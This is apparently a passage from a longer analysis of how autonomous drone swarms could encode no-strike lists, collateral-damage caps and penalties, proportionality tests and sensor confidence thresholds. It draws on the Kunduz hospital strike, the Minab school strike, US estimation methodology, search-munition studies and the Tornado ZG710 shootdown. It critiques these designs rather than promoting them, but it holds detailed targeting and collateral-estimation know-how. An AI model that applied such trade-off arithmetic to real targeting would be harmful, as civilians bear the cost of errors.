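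The crew was looking for a different compound, which US forces believed the Taliban held. The aircraft had moved to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates pointed to an empty field. The crew searched the area, found the hospital about 300 metres away and asked whether it was the right place. The troops on the ground could not see it, but they confirmed that it was. The crew later moved overhead, entered the coordinates again and found the real target. But the troops had described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which seemed to fit the hospital, so the crew went back to it.

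The aircrew watched the MSF hospital in Kunduz for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds over half an hour. The investigation counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. US Central Command (CENTCOM) later acknowledged MSF's higher figure in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, but said that nobody had independently verified it.

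CENTCOM says that the crew lacked "ready access" to the database during the strike. The investigation also found that the no-strike list never reached them, but concluded that they should have called the operations centre and asked for it, which a swarm out of contact could not do.

The stage at which the no-strike list was checked would have mattered a great deal. Removing listed places before the attack would have left the intended compound available, because it was not the hospital. The mistake arose afterwards, when the crew aimed at the wrong building. They knew the coordinates of the building they were watching, and comparing those with the list before release would have revealed that it was the hospital. That check works only if the list is on board. A forbidden object class trained on red crosses and red crescents would probably not have helped, since the roof carried two MSF flags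 and no recognised emblem. A buffer could have prevented the attack at the planning stage, but the 450-metre buffer from the invented mission would also have ruled out the intended target, which CENTCOM puts about 400 metres from the hospital.

After the strike, CENTCOM (2016) announced that aircraft would carry the no-strike database from take-off "to minimize the reliance on post-launch communications". A swarm expected to face jamming needs the same arrangement. However, its copy can't be updated while communications are jammed, so it will omit a clinic that opens an hour after launch. Nobody can call the drones off during jamming either. MSF began telephoning US officials 11 minutes after the first rounds, and the firing continued for another 19 minutes even though the radios were working.

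### Minab, 28 February 2026

The protected site at Kunduz was on the no-strike list, but the US strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, appears to have begun with a mistake on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible for the Tomahawk missile strike. The Times and Reuters (2026) both cited outdated targeting data as a possible cause, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the error was probably on the target list. According to The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Times, Defense Intelligence Agency data labelled the building a military target because it had once belonged to the naval base next door.

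The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and that investigators found flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI had contributed. The Pentagon had not released its final report by mid-October, and most of the details come from unnamed officials. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, a UN fact-finding mission found that US forces acted on intelligence placing a senior commander at the site, failed to verify it adequately and were reckless about the risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The accounts differ on which intelligence mattered most, but they agree that people planned the strike without properly checking what the building had become.

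If nobody records that a barracks has become a school, the no-strike list has no entry for it, all the checks described above will allow the attack, and an accurate strike will destroy the school. The protection has to come from the target list, for instance by recording when each target was last verified and removing those not verified recently enough.

The Pentagon's software apparently had a weaker version of this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". A warning leaves the target available, whereas an expiry date written as a hard constraint would remove it from the auction. A planner could still defeat the constraint before launch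 by entering a new date without checking the building. The time limit would also have to vary by target, perhaps hours for a mobile launcher and months for a bunker. Entries on the no-strike list should not expire in this way. An old entry for a hospital should stay in force until someone confirms that the hospital is gone.

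## Collateral limits as caps and as costs

Most civilians near a battlefield live in ordinary houses that are not on any no-strike list. The collateral limit defines how much risk to them a commander may accept to destroy a target. A planner can write this limit as a hard constraint (a cap) or as a cost for each expected civilian death. Both require an estimate of the expected harm, which armed forces already have procedures for producing.

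### How US planners estimate the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01, describes a method with five levels. At each of the first four, an analyst marks out a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with an allowance for errors in aiming and in locating the target. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and tries again with tighter restrictions on the weapon. For guided weapons, the levels work like this:

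| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Almost any weapon |
| 2 | Any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | One particular warhead | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that bursts underground or inside the target building | That warhead, with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier | The analyst estimates casualties |

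A "low" result still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open in summer clothing has less than a 10% chance of a serious or fatal wound. Level 4 assumes civilians are indoors and uses a limit of 1% structural damage to their buildings.

Level 5 is for attacks where some harm looks unavoidable, and for certain targets such as buildings with both military and civilian uses. The analyst measures the floor area inside the hazard area and looks up how many people such a building usually holds per 1,000 square feet, by day or by night. The analyst then applies a casualty factor, the fraction of those people likely to be hurt or killed. The 2009 edition sets this factor at 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius, and at 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

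Suppose a two-storey house has 2,400 square feet of floor, all inside the hazard area, and the table gives 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night, so the house holds six people. If the house is in the outer half of the radius, the harm estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2. If one corner crosses into the inner half, the estimate is 6. Shifting the swarm's aim point by a metre could therefore triple the estimated harm, although the danger to the occupants has barely changed.

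This figure counts the injured as well as the dead, so a planner cannot copy it into a formula that penalizes deaths. The instruction also warns against presenting it as an expected "casualty count". But a utility function that subtracts points in proportion to the estimate treats it as the number of people the attack will harm.

The method also ignores passing cars and pedestrians whose presence planners cannot predict. A later edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), also excludes secondary explosions and assumes that weapons, "including guidance systems", work as designed. A drone that has lost GPS breaks that assumption. If it may be 400 metres from its calculated position, a radius worked out for a weapon with good guidance is of little use for predicting which house it will hit.

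Omitting secondary explosions matters for drones trained to recognise fuel tanks or ammunition stores. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's account, reported by Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused had he known. If a swarm had used the same low estimate, the strike would have satisfied any cap and incurred almost no penalty.

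There is also no good evidence of how accurate the estimates usually are. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study recommended checking the method against real outcomes in 2010, and that a follow-on study repeated the recommendation in 2018. Larry Lewis, who worked on both, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon replied that measuring the effect of one tool is generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. That is a fair objection to crediting software with a fall in casualties, but analysts could still compare the predicted harm from a single strike with the actual harm.

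### The number that sent a decision upward

For years US forces compared the Level 5 estimate with a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction defines this as the number of casualties above which a combatant commander must refer the target to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision. It gives no figure because each operation's rules of engagement set the value.

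Defense Daily reports a limit of 30 civilian deaths for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration the limit was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said the limit also varied with the person targeted. It would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

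The cutoff determined who could approve an attack, and commanders could ask to exceed it. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request authority for a value of 15. He said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". A planner setting a cap for a swarm in the same campaign would have had to choose between the ordinary value, which would forbid attacks that Austin always approved, and 15, which would allow them all in advance, including any that he might have refused after hearing the details.

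The Pentagon says it stopped using cutoff values in 2018 and removed them from edition C of the instruction because they were not "effective or useful". Edition C is classified. A Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus for training analysts cites a later edition, E, dated 31 July 2024. Rules of engagement are usually secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a current operation has an equivalent number.

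People outside the Pentagon disagreed about the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that setting a number forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable before an operation begins. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less harm. David Deptula, a retired general, replied that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. But all three were discussing numbers that people could override, so their arguments apply only partly to a cap on a swarm out of contact.

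### A house beside the launcher

Ignoring the hospital in the invented mission, suppose a house stands near the rocket launcher, so that each shot at the launcher carries 0.5 expected civilian deaths. That could mean a one-in-two chance of killing one person, or a one-in-ten chance of killing five. If the planner subtracts 4 points per expected death, every bid for the launcher falls by 2 points. At 8 points per expected death, every bid falls by 4.

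| Target and charge | First drone | Second drone | Third drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Launcher, 6, no charge | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Launcher, 6, at 4 points per death | 1.6 | −0.56 | −1.42 |
| Launcher, 6, at 8 points per death | −0.4 | −2.56 | −3.42 |
| Truck, 2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

With no penalty for deaths, two drones attack the radar and two attack the launcher, which gives 1.0 expected deaths. With a penalty of 4 points per death, the four largest gains are 6.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2, so two drones attack the radar, one attacks the launcher and one attacks the truck. Expected deaths fall to 0.5. At 8 points per death, three drones attack the radar and one attacks the truck, and no planned attack puts the house at risk.

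The plan changes only at certain values of the penalty per death. Any penalty between 0.48 and 5.28 points produces the same allocation, so a planner who tests the software at 1 point and again at 5 would see no difference and might conclude that the setting hardly matters. Just above 5.28, the plan drops the launcher because assigning a third drone to the radar gains more.

Now suppose the launcher begins shelling friendly troops, and the commander raises its value from 6 to 9. The radar is still worth more, so the ranking is unchanged. Even at 8 points per death, the first drone on the launcher now gains 5.4 − 4 = 1.4, more than the third drone would gain on the radar. The swarm attacks the launcher again, and the expected deaths return to 0.5. The commander wanted the launcher destroyed sooner and may not have known that the change also raised the number of civilian deaths the software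 would allow.

That number is easy to work out. Divide the gain from a shot by the charge per death, and the result is the greatest expected harm at which the shot still scores above zero:

| Target and value | Highest expected deaths at 4 points | Highest expected deaths at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Launcher, 6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Launcher, 9 | 1.35 | 0.675 |
| Truck, 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

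These figures apply to the first drone assigned to each target, when no other target offers more. Ignoring the chance of a miss, a penalty of 4 points per death equates one expected death with destroying two supply trucks, or two-fifths of a radar. At 8 points, the equivalent is four trucks or four-fifths of a radar. A commander who would never write "two trucks per civilian" in an order can approve that trade-off by accepting a default setting, so the planner should show the table of accepted deaths alongside the penalty.

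Rescaling the target values can also undo the protection. If they become 100, 60 and 20 while the charge stays at 4 points per death, the first launcher shot scores 34 and the second 12.4, ahead of the truck's 12. Two drones then attack the launcher, as they did when the house carried no charge.

### What a cap does differently

A cap of 0.3 expected deaths per attack can replace the charge. The cap excludes the launcher, whatever its value, because attacking it would cause 0.5 expected deaths. Three drones then go to the radar and one to the truck, which is the same plan that a charge of 8 points per death produced when the launcher was worth 6.

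But a cap does not penalize harm below its limit. If the house were near the truck instead of the launcher, with 0.25 expected deaths per shot, a fifth drone would attack the truck under the cap, because 0.25 is below the limit of 0.3 and the gain of 1.2 is more than the 0.96 available at the radar. With a penalty of 8 points per expected death, the truck would score 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and the fifth drone would go to the radar. The cap therefore allows 0.25 expected deaths in an attack on a supply truck but forbids 0.5 in an attack on a launcher that is firing on troops.

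Many planners would therefore want both a penalty to discourage harm below the limit and a cap to stop a high target value from outweighing unlimited harm. Another option is to vary the cap by target, as Gersten describes. Caps of 1.0 for the radar, 0.5 for the launcher and zero for the truck reflect the targets' importance, and an officer can read them without doing any arithmetic.

The cap also depends on what the estimate measures. An expected value of 0.25 deaths can mean a one-in-four chance of killing one person or a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 25. A commander who fears a mass killing needs an additional limit on the worst plausible result, such as a rule excluding any building that might hold more than ten people.

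### Four small attacks and one total

A cap on expected deaths per attack does not cap the total across attacks. Four attacks at 0.25 expected deaths each all meet a cap of 0.3, but their total is 1.0. If each attack has a one-in-four chance of killing one person, and the chances are independent, the probability that somebody dies is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. With forty drones each attacking one such target, the expected number of deaths is ten, even though every attack is within the cap.

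The US method rounds each casualty estimate up to a whole number. This doesn't affect a whole-number cap on a single attack, since an estimate of 1.2 exceeds a cap of 1 whether or not it is rounded to 2. But it can affect a limit on a whole operation. Four estimates of 0.25 add up to 1 before rounding and 4 afterwards, so an order limiting an operation to three casualties would permit all four attacks without rounding and forbid the last with it.

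A swarm with working radio links can share a running total of collateral damage and allow no more once the total reaches the limit. If the drones lose contact with each other, each one has a record only of its own actions. If four drones each carry a copy of a mission limit of 1.0, each may then treat the whole amount as still available, and together they could cause 4.0.

The safe method is to divide the total before launch. With equal shares of 0.25, the drones can never exceed 1.0, however badly the radio works. But no drone can attack the launcher, which needs 0.5, even though the total would allow two such shots. The planner could give 0.5 each to two drones and nothing to the other two. Any attack on the launcher would then depend on those two drones surviving and being close enough to reach it. Equal shares also shrink as the swarm grows. With forty drones, each would have 0.025, too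 little for any attack near an occupied house.

Drones could trade shares while in contact, provided that the giver deducts its share before it transmits and the receiver adds the share only when the message arrives. A lost message then wastes some of the allowance. If the giver instead waited for an acknowledgement before deducting, and the acknowledgement was lost, both drones could use the same share. The rest of the swarm must also treat a missing drone's share as used, because the drone may have attacked before it went silent.

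A cap on total collateral also complicates the auction. Suppose only 0.5 of the cap remains. Attacking the launcher would add 3.6 to the score and use all of the remaining 0.5, while attacking either of two other targets would add 2.4 and use 0.25. An auction that awards the largest bid first sends a drone to the launcher and gains 3.6, although attacking the other two would gain 4.8. With enough small targets, the loss can be arbitrarily large, so the auction is no longer guaranteed to reach half the best score.

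### What the law asks

The legal test is the rule of proportionality, which differs from all of these settings. Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from an attack, and it doesn't set a number of civilian deaths that destroying a radar would justify.

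A cap reflects only one side of that comparison. It can forbid a lawful attack, which is within a commander's discretion, but it can also allow an unlawful one. If the truck turns out to be empty and abandoned, destroying it may not justify 0.25 expected deaths, but the attack would still pass a cap of 0.3.

A fixed penalty for collateral harm does weigh harm against advantage, but it measures advantage by the target's value on the priority list, which reflects what the commander wanted before launch. If the radar mattered because aircraft were due to pass within its range that night, destroying it gains much less once they have returned home, yet the software still bids as if it were worth 10. The truck could be worth more than 2 if it is carrying the launcher's last rockets. A planner could add conditions for such changes, but only for those that somebody foresaw and that the drone's sensors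 can detect.

A fixed penalty per death also keeps the exchange rate between deaths and target value constant. At 8 points per death, a target worth 8,000 could justify almost 600 expected deaths with a 0.6 chance of success. Many people would say that a claim that the deaths are "excessive" becomes harder to rebut as they increase, whatever the target. A penalty that grows with each additional death would reflect this better, though someone would have to choose how fast it grows. The legal test also covers injuries and damage to homes, which a penalty for deaths leaves out.

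Even when an attack passes the proportionality test, the attacker must also take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, for instance by choosing a more accurate weapon or a different time. If the utility function only caps expected deaths, a drone has no reason to prefer a safe approach to the radar over one that risks 0.29 deaths. Adding a penalty for expected deaths gives it a reason. When the commander must make these judgements, and whether making them before launch is enough, is a separate legal question.

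### A formula for proportionality

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a targeting system that would compute the legal tests. It would list the available decisions, each a combination of target, weapon and method, and predict the possible results of each and their probabilities. People would first label many example results with numbers for military advantage and harm to civilians. A statistical model trained on those labels would score new results, and the system would weight these scores by probability to get an expected advantage, MA, and an expected incidental harm, IH.

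The proportionality test is IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The system discards any decision whose ratio exceeds p, because it is illegal. Further filters enforce treaty bans, the commander's goals, the duty to minimise harm and the duty to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer similar advantage. The system ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

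If the expected gain in the invented mission counts as the advantage (MA), the first shot at the launcher has an IH / MA ratio of 0.5 / 3.6, or 0.139. It passes if the legal threshold p is 0.25 and fails if p is 0.125. Charges of 4 and 8 points per death gave the same results, because IH / MA ≤ p means the same as MA − IH / p ≥ 0. A threshold of p is therefore equivalent to a charge of 1 / p points per death.

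The test changes how targets are ranked, because it does not subtract harm from the score of a decision that passes. With p at one-sixth, or 6 points per death, the launcher passes and keeps its full score of 3.6, so a drone attacks it. In the auction that subtracts harm, the launcher would have scored 0.6 at the same rate, and the drone would have been the third sent to the radar instead. Kwik and colleagues leave the remaining harm to the minimisation filters.

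Those filters need careful programming. As written, the minimisation rule selects a decision only if its ratio of harm to advantage is strictly lower than that of every other decision. The radar and the truck both have a ratio of zero when no civilians are near them, so the rule selects neither. The rule for targets of similar advantage picks the second of two targets whenever its condition fails, so its choice between the radar and the truck depends on which is listed first. A programmer could repair both rules, for example by skipping the minimisation test where there is no civilian harm, as the paper suggests for purely military areas. The legal texts behind the filters do not have these errors, because an officer reading them knows that a rule about similar targets does not apply to dissimilar ones.

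The main objection to any system that weighs military advantage against civilian harm is that both are matters of judgement with no common unit. Kwik and colleagues accept that commanders do not put numbers on either. They reply that the law sets no rigid standard for how a commander should assess them, which leaves room for a system that learns from human assessments. This answers the claim that the law rules out a learned score, but it doesn't show that the score can be trusted. If half the annotators rate an outcome 2 and half rate it 8, a regression will tend towards 5, a rating that none of them gave. An annotator rating examples in an office also doesn't know what a particular radar will affect on the night of the attack.

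Another objection is that a learned model's scores may come with no explanation. Kwik and colleagues answer by keeping the legal tests as explicit rules and using opaque methods only for prediction and scoring. An investigator could then see that a launcher passed because 0.139 was below 0.25. That would help to find a wrong threshold or a faulty rule, but not an error in the estimates that were divided to get 0.139, which were 0.5 expected deaths and 3.6 points of advantage.

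The paper doesn't propose a value for p or claim that anyone could build the system today. Its stated aim is to show that the tests can be programmed. It recommends checking the accuracy of the learned parts statistically. Investigators could check predicted deaths this way if they counted the dead after each strike. They could not check p this way, because no record of past attacks contains the correct number of deaths to accept in an attack on a radar. Someone with the authority to answer for that number would have to choose it.

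## Engagement criteria as thresholds on sensor evidence

The calculations so far have assumed that the drones correctly identified the radar and the military truck. A drone has only sensor readings, such as a camera image or a patch of heat, and its engagement criteria must specify which readings justify an attack. An officer can order troops to fire only on "positively identified" launchers, or on vehicles that commit a "hostile act", and rely on the troops to interpret those terms. For software, each term must be defined by measurements, with a numerical threshold for how closely the readings must match.

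### From an order to a target profile

Together, these measurements make up a target profile, the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target. *Target profiles* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for the British weapons-monitoring group Article 36, contrasts a gunner, who chooses where and when a shell explodes, with a soldier laying a mine, who chooses what kind of thing will set it off.

A mine's target profile can be a single weight threshold. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine goes off under more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. The designers intended these thresholds for soldiers and tanks, but a small child weighs more than 10 kilograms and a school bus far more than 150. A narrower profile would catch fewer unintended people and vehicles, but it would also miss real targets whose readings are slightly unusual. A crude profile needs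 tighter control over where the weapon operates. For example, Moyes describes a weapon that homes in on engine heat, which could kill many civilians if used against armoured vehicles on a road that cars also use.

In the invented mission, the commander might order an attack on "a positively identified launcher that has fired on our troops from the valley". A planner could turn the order into three conditions:

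| Words in the order | Condition in the software | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Positively identified launcher | The image classifier gives "launcher" at least 0.9 | A crane truck with its boom lowered |
| Has fired on our troops | A heat flash within 50 metres in the last ten minutes | A car parked where a shell has just landed |
| From the valley | The calculated position is inside a drawn area | A vehicle outside the valley, if the drone's position estimate is wrong |

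The drone attacks only if all three conditions hold. Each condition sets an exact cutoff, which the order did not. A launcher that fired eleven minutes ago fails the second condition, even though every soldier it fired on would call the shelling a hostile act.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes a widespread assumption that operators define the target profile and the weapon then searches for matches. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that users who rely on such general profiles cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike.

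### Surrender, wounds and intent

A rocket launch gives off heat that a sensor can detect, so software can test for at least some hostile acts. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender, but surrender is harder to detect because they may raise their hands, wave a shirt or leave their rifles in a heap. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, but it would probably miss a launcher crew who had switched off the engine and were sitting by the road with their helmets off.

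The law also protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight. From 200 metres up, an unconscious man and a sniper lying in wait may look the same. Intent is even harder to measure with a sensor. A car speeding towards a checkpoint may carry a bomb or a woman in labour. Soldiers can find out which by shouting or firing a warning shot and watching how the driver reacts. A drone that cannot signal to the driver has only the car's speed and direction as evidence.

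These criteria are hard to test because surrenders are rare. If one group of soldiers in a thousand is surrendering, software that always returns "not surrendering" is right 99.9% of the time. The planner must also choose what the drone does when its sensors don't show whether people are surrendering. If the software attacks unless it detects a surrender, it will attack everyone whose surrender it misses, but if it requires proof that nobody is surrendering, it will hardly ever attack people.

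Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels* describes profiles as "a simplification of reality" and says that a machine does not recognise a person as a person. The group wants a ban on weapons that target people. A planner can avoid part of the problem by writing profiles only for objects such as radars and trucks, but a truck still has a driver, who may be signalling surrender with a white cloth hung from the window.

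### The threshold inside a utility function

When sensors can measure a criterion, recognition software usually reports its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the object belongs to a class. The planner can require a fixed minimum confidence or use the utility function to determine when an attack is worth the risk of a mistake.

Suppose an object is either the target or something protected, such as a bus. Let p be the confidence that it is the target, G the expected gain from attacking the target and L the expected loss from attacking the bus. An attack then scores pG − (1 − p)L on average, and holding back scores zero. The attack scores higher when

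p > L / (L + G)

If the planner sets L at 20, the first drone on each target in the invented mission needs the following confidence:

| Target and value | Gain from a correct attack | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 10 | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| Launcher, 6 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Launcher, 9 | 5.4 | 0.79 |
| Truck, 2 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

A higher priority therefore lowers the standard of proof. The software allows an attack on a possible radar with almost one chance in four of hitting the bus, but on a possible truck with only about one in eighteen. If the commander raises the launcher's priority from 6 to 9 because it is shelling friendly troops, a vehicle that scores 0.8 as a launcher can then be attacked. If that vehicle is a bus, its passengers are in more danger although nothing about the bus has changed.

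Rescaling the values is more harmful. If they become 100, 60 and 20 while the loss stays at 20, the thresholds fall to 0.25, 0.36 and 0.63, and the drone would attack a possible radar that was three times as likely to be a bus.

A fixed threshold prevents all of this. If every attack requires 0.95, the commander's changes to the values affect only the order in which the drones prefer their targets. The objection is that a fixed threshold treats the same mistake inconsistently. Requiring 0.95 implies a loss of 114 for hitting the bus when the software might be confusing it with a radar, but about 23 when it might be confusing it with a truck. This inconsistency matters if holding back also leads to deaths, for example when the radar is guiding missiles towards a transport aircraft. But the passengers have the same claim to be spared whatever their bus resembles, and a commander who wants a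 lower standard for radars can write one into the orders, where other people can see it. The two methods can also be combined. Adding a fixed minimum of 0.9 to the utility calculation would set the threshold at 0.9 for the radar and the launcher and 0.94 for the truck.

The formula assumes that a drone gains nothing by holding back. If it could instead gain V elsewhere, the threshold rises to (L + V) / (L + G). A drone that could join the attack on a confirmed radar for a gain of 2.4 would need a probability of 0.95 before attacking the possible launcher. Once its battery is too low to reach the radar, the threshold falls to 0.85, even though the evidence about the vehicle is the same.

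The formula also assumes that anything other than the target is protected. Suppose the software gives an object a 0.80 probability of being a launcher, 0.15 of being a boulder and 0.05 of being a bus. The attack scores 2.88 − 1.0 = 1.88, which is positive, so the utility function permits it even though 0.80 is below the launcher's threshold of 0.85. Whether the attack is acceptable depends on the one-in-twenty chance of hitting a bus, which a single threshold on "launcher" does not measure. A planner could add a separate limit on the probability that the object is protected.

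### When most vehicles are something else

A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence score the software compares with it. Suppose 200 vehicles are moving through a district and 5 of them are launchers. The software detects 95% of launchers and mistakes 2% of the 195 other vehicles for launchers. On average, it raises 8.65 alarms, 4.75 for launchers and 3.9 for other vehicles, so about 45% of its alarms are wrong.

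In a test on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 98% of the same software's alarms would be correct. Software calibrated on that test could report a confidence of 0.98 for vehicles that are launchers only 55% of the time. That confidence would meet every threshold in the table above, although the true probability is too low for any of them.

In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion forum, an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that software recommends with "Confidence point nine four". The officer cannot tell how far to trust that figure without knowing how common such targets are in the area and what else there resembles them.

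Software can correct for rarity if somebody supplies the proportion of launchers beforehand, but that figure goes out of date as the swarm destroys launchers. After the swarm has destroyed four of the five, the 195 other vehicles still produce an average of 3.9 false alarms, while the last launcher produces only 0.95 true alarms, so about four in five alarms are wrong.

An alarm in the original district would reach the launcher's threshold of 0.85 only if the software mistook no more than about 0.44% of other vehicles for launchers, less than a quarter of its actual rate. If errors were independent, requiring two alarms for the same vehicle would cut the false alarms from 3.9 to 0.08, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be wrong. But a crane truck that resembles a launcher in one picture will probably resemble it in the next, so the second look should come from another direction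 or another kind of sensor.

### Studies of search munitions

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology studied this problem for wide-area search munitions, which fly over an area looking for targets and destroy themselves when they attack. David Jacques and Meir Pachter developed much of the theory. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) defines the false target attack rate as the density of lookalikes on the ground multiplied by the chance that the software misclassifies each one. If this rate is α per square kilometre, the chance of searching an area A without attacking a lookalike is e^(−αA).

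A munition that attacks a lookalike never reaches the real target. Jacques considers a munition that searches 50 square kilometres for one target, with a 0.8 chance of recognising it and a 0.8 chance of then destroying it. By his formula, the munition succeeds 62% of the time when the rate of false attacks is 0.001 per square kilometre, 50% when it is 0.01 and 13% when it is 0.1. He reports that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the "single most critical factor" in the success of such weapons.

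The rate depends on where the munition searches, so a manufacturer cannot state it in a specification. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. The planner therefore has to estimate it for each mission.

The US military developed such a munition, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, it could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. Work, a former deputy defense secretary, says that the tests succeeded but that Pentagon leaders never fielded it, because they feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer flights.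 Jacques's formula supports their concern. Even a rate of 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre gives an average of 1.6 over that area. If the area contained no real target, the munition would attack something else in about 80% of its searches.

Jacques's success formula counts a false attack only as a wasted munition. Kish's 2005 dissertation, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, which Jacques supervised, adds a limit on false attacks. The software maximises the chance of attacking a target while keeping the chance of a false attack below a figure that the planner chooses. In Kish's example, a commander wants more than a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking anything else, but the analysts find that the vehicle cannot meet both requirements. They give the commander a curve showing which combinations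 it can achieve, so that the commander can choose which requirement to relax. For a swarm out of contact, the analysts and commander have to settle this before launch.

Kish counts civilians, decoys and objects of little value as false targets, so his limit, if set at 30%, applies equally to a bus and a plywood decoy. Jacques's more detailed model sorts lookalikes into types, so a planner could use it to set a much lower limit for civilian vehicles.

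*Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) calculates how much such a limit reduces the chance of attacking the target. In his main case, one target lies among an average of 25 lookalikes. The threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the target, 53.5%, also gives a 31.8% chance of attacking a lookalike. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% reduces the chance of attacking the target to 48.3%. Software that maximises only the chance of attacking the target would always choose the first threshold, because its score includes no penalty for attacking a lookalike.

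Rosario also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a limit on false attacks, the best schedule ends with the munition attacking whatever it meets. The munition has no use after the search, so in this model nothing is lost by attacking a doubtful object in the last minutes. Under most limits on false attacks, the threshold never loosens that far. Kish's schedules also loosen the threshold as time runs out, though more gradually when the limit is tight.

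### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at it. The battery's computer identified such missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad", and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on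 the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal also counted towards a hostile classification. The Tornado's transponder should have replied automatically, but it had a fault that the crew did not know about. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy missile, because friendly aircraft with faulty transponders may also fail to reply.

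In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, American officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board agreed that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the attack, but it also blamed the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and airspace planning. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent the misidentification of a friendly aircraft. The British account is more useful for writing a profile, because transponders will sometimes fail.

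People made the decision to fire. They had about a minute to make it, and they complied with their rules of engagement. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person who sees only the label "anti-radiation missile" can't easily correct for classification criteria that are too broad.

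The battery's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. It lacked the wider picture of the airspace and the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The board believed that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A swarm out of contact would be in a similar position but would have no relay.

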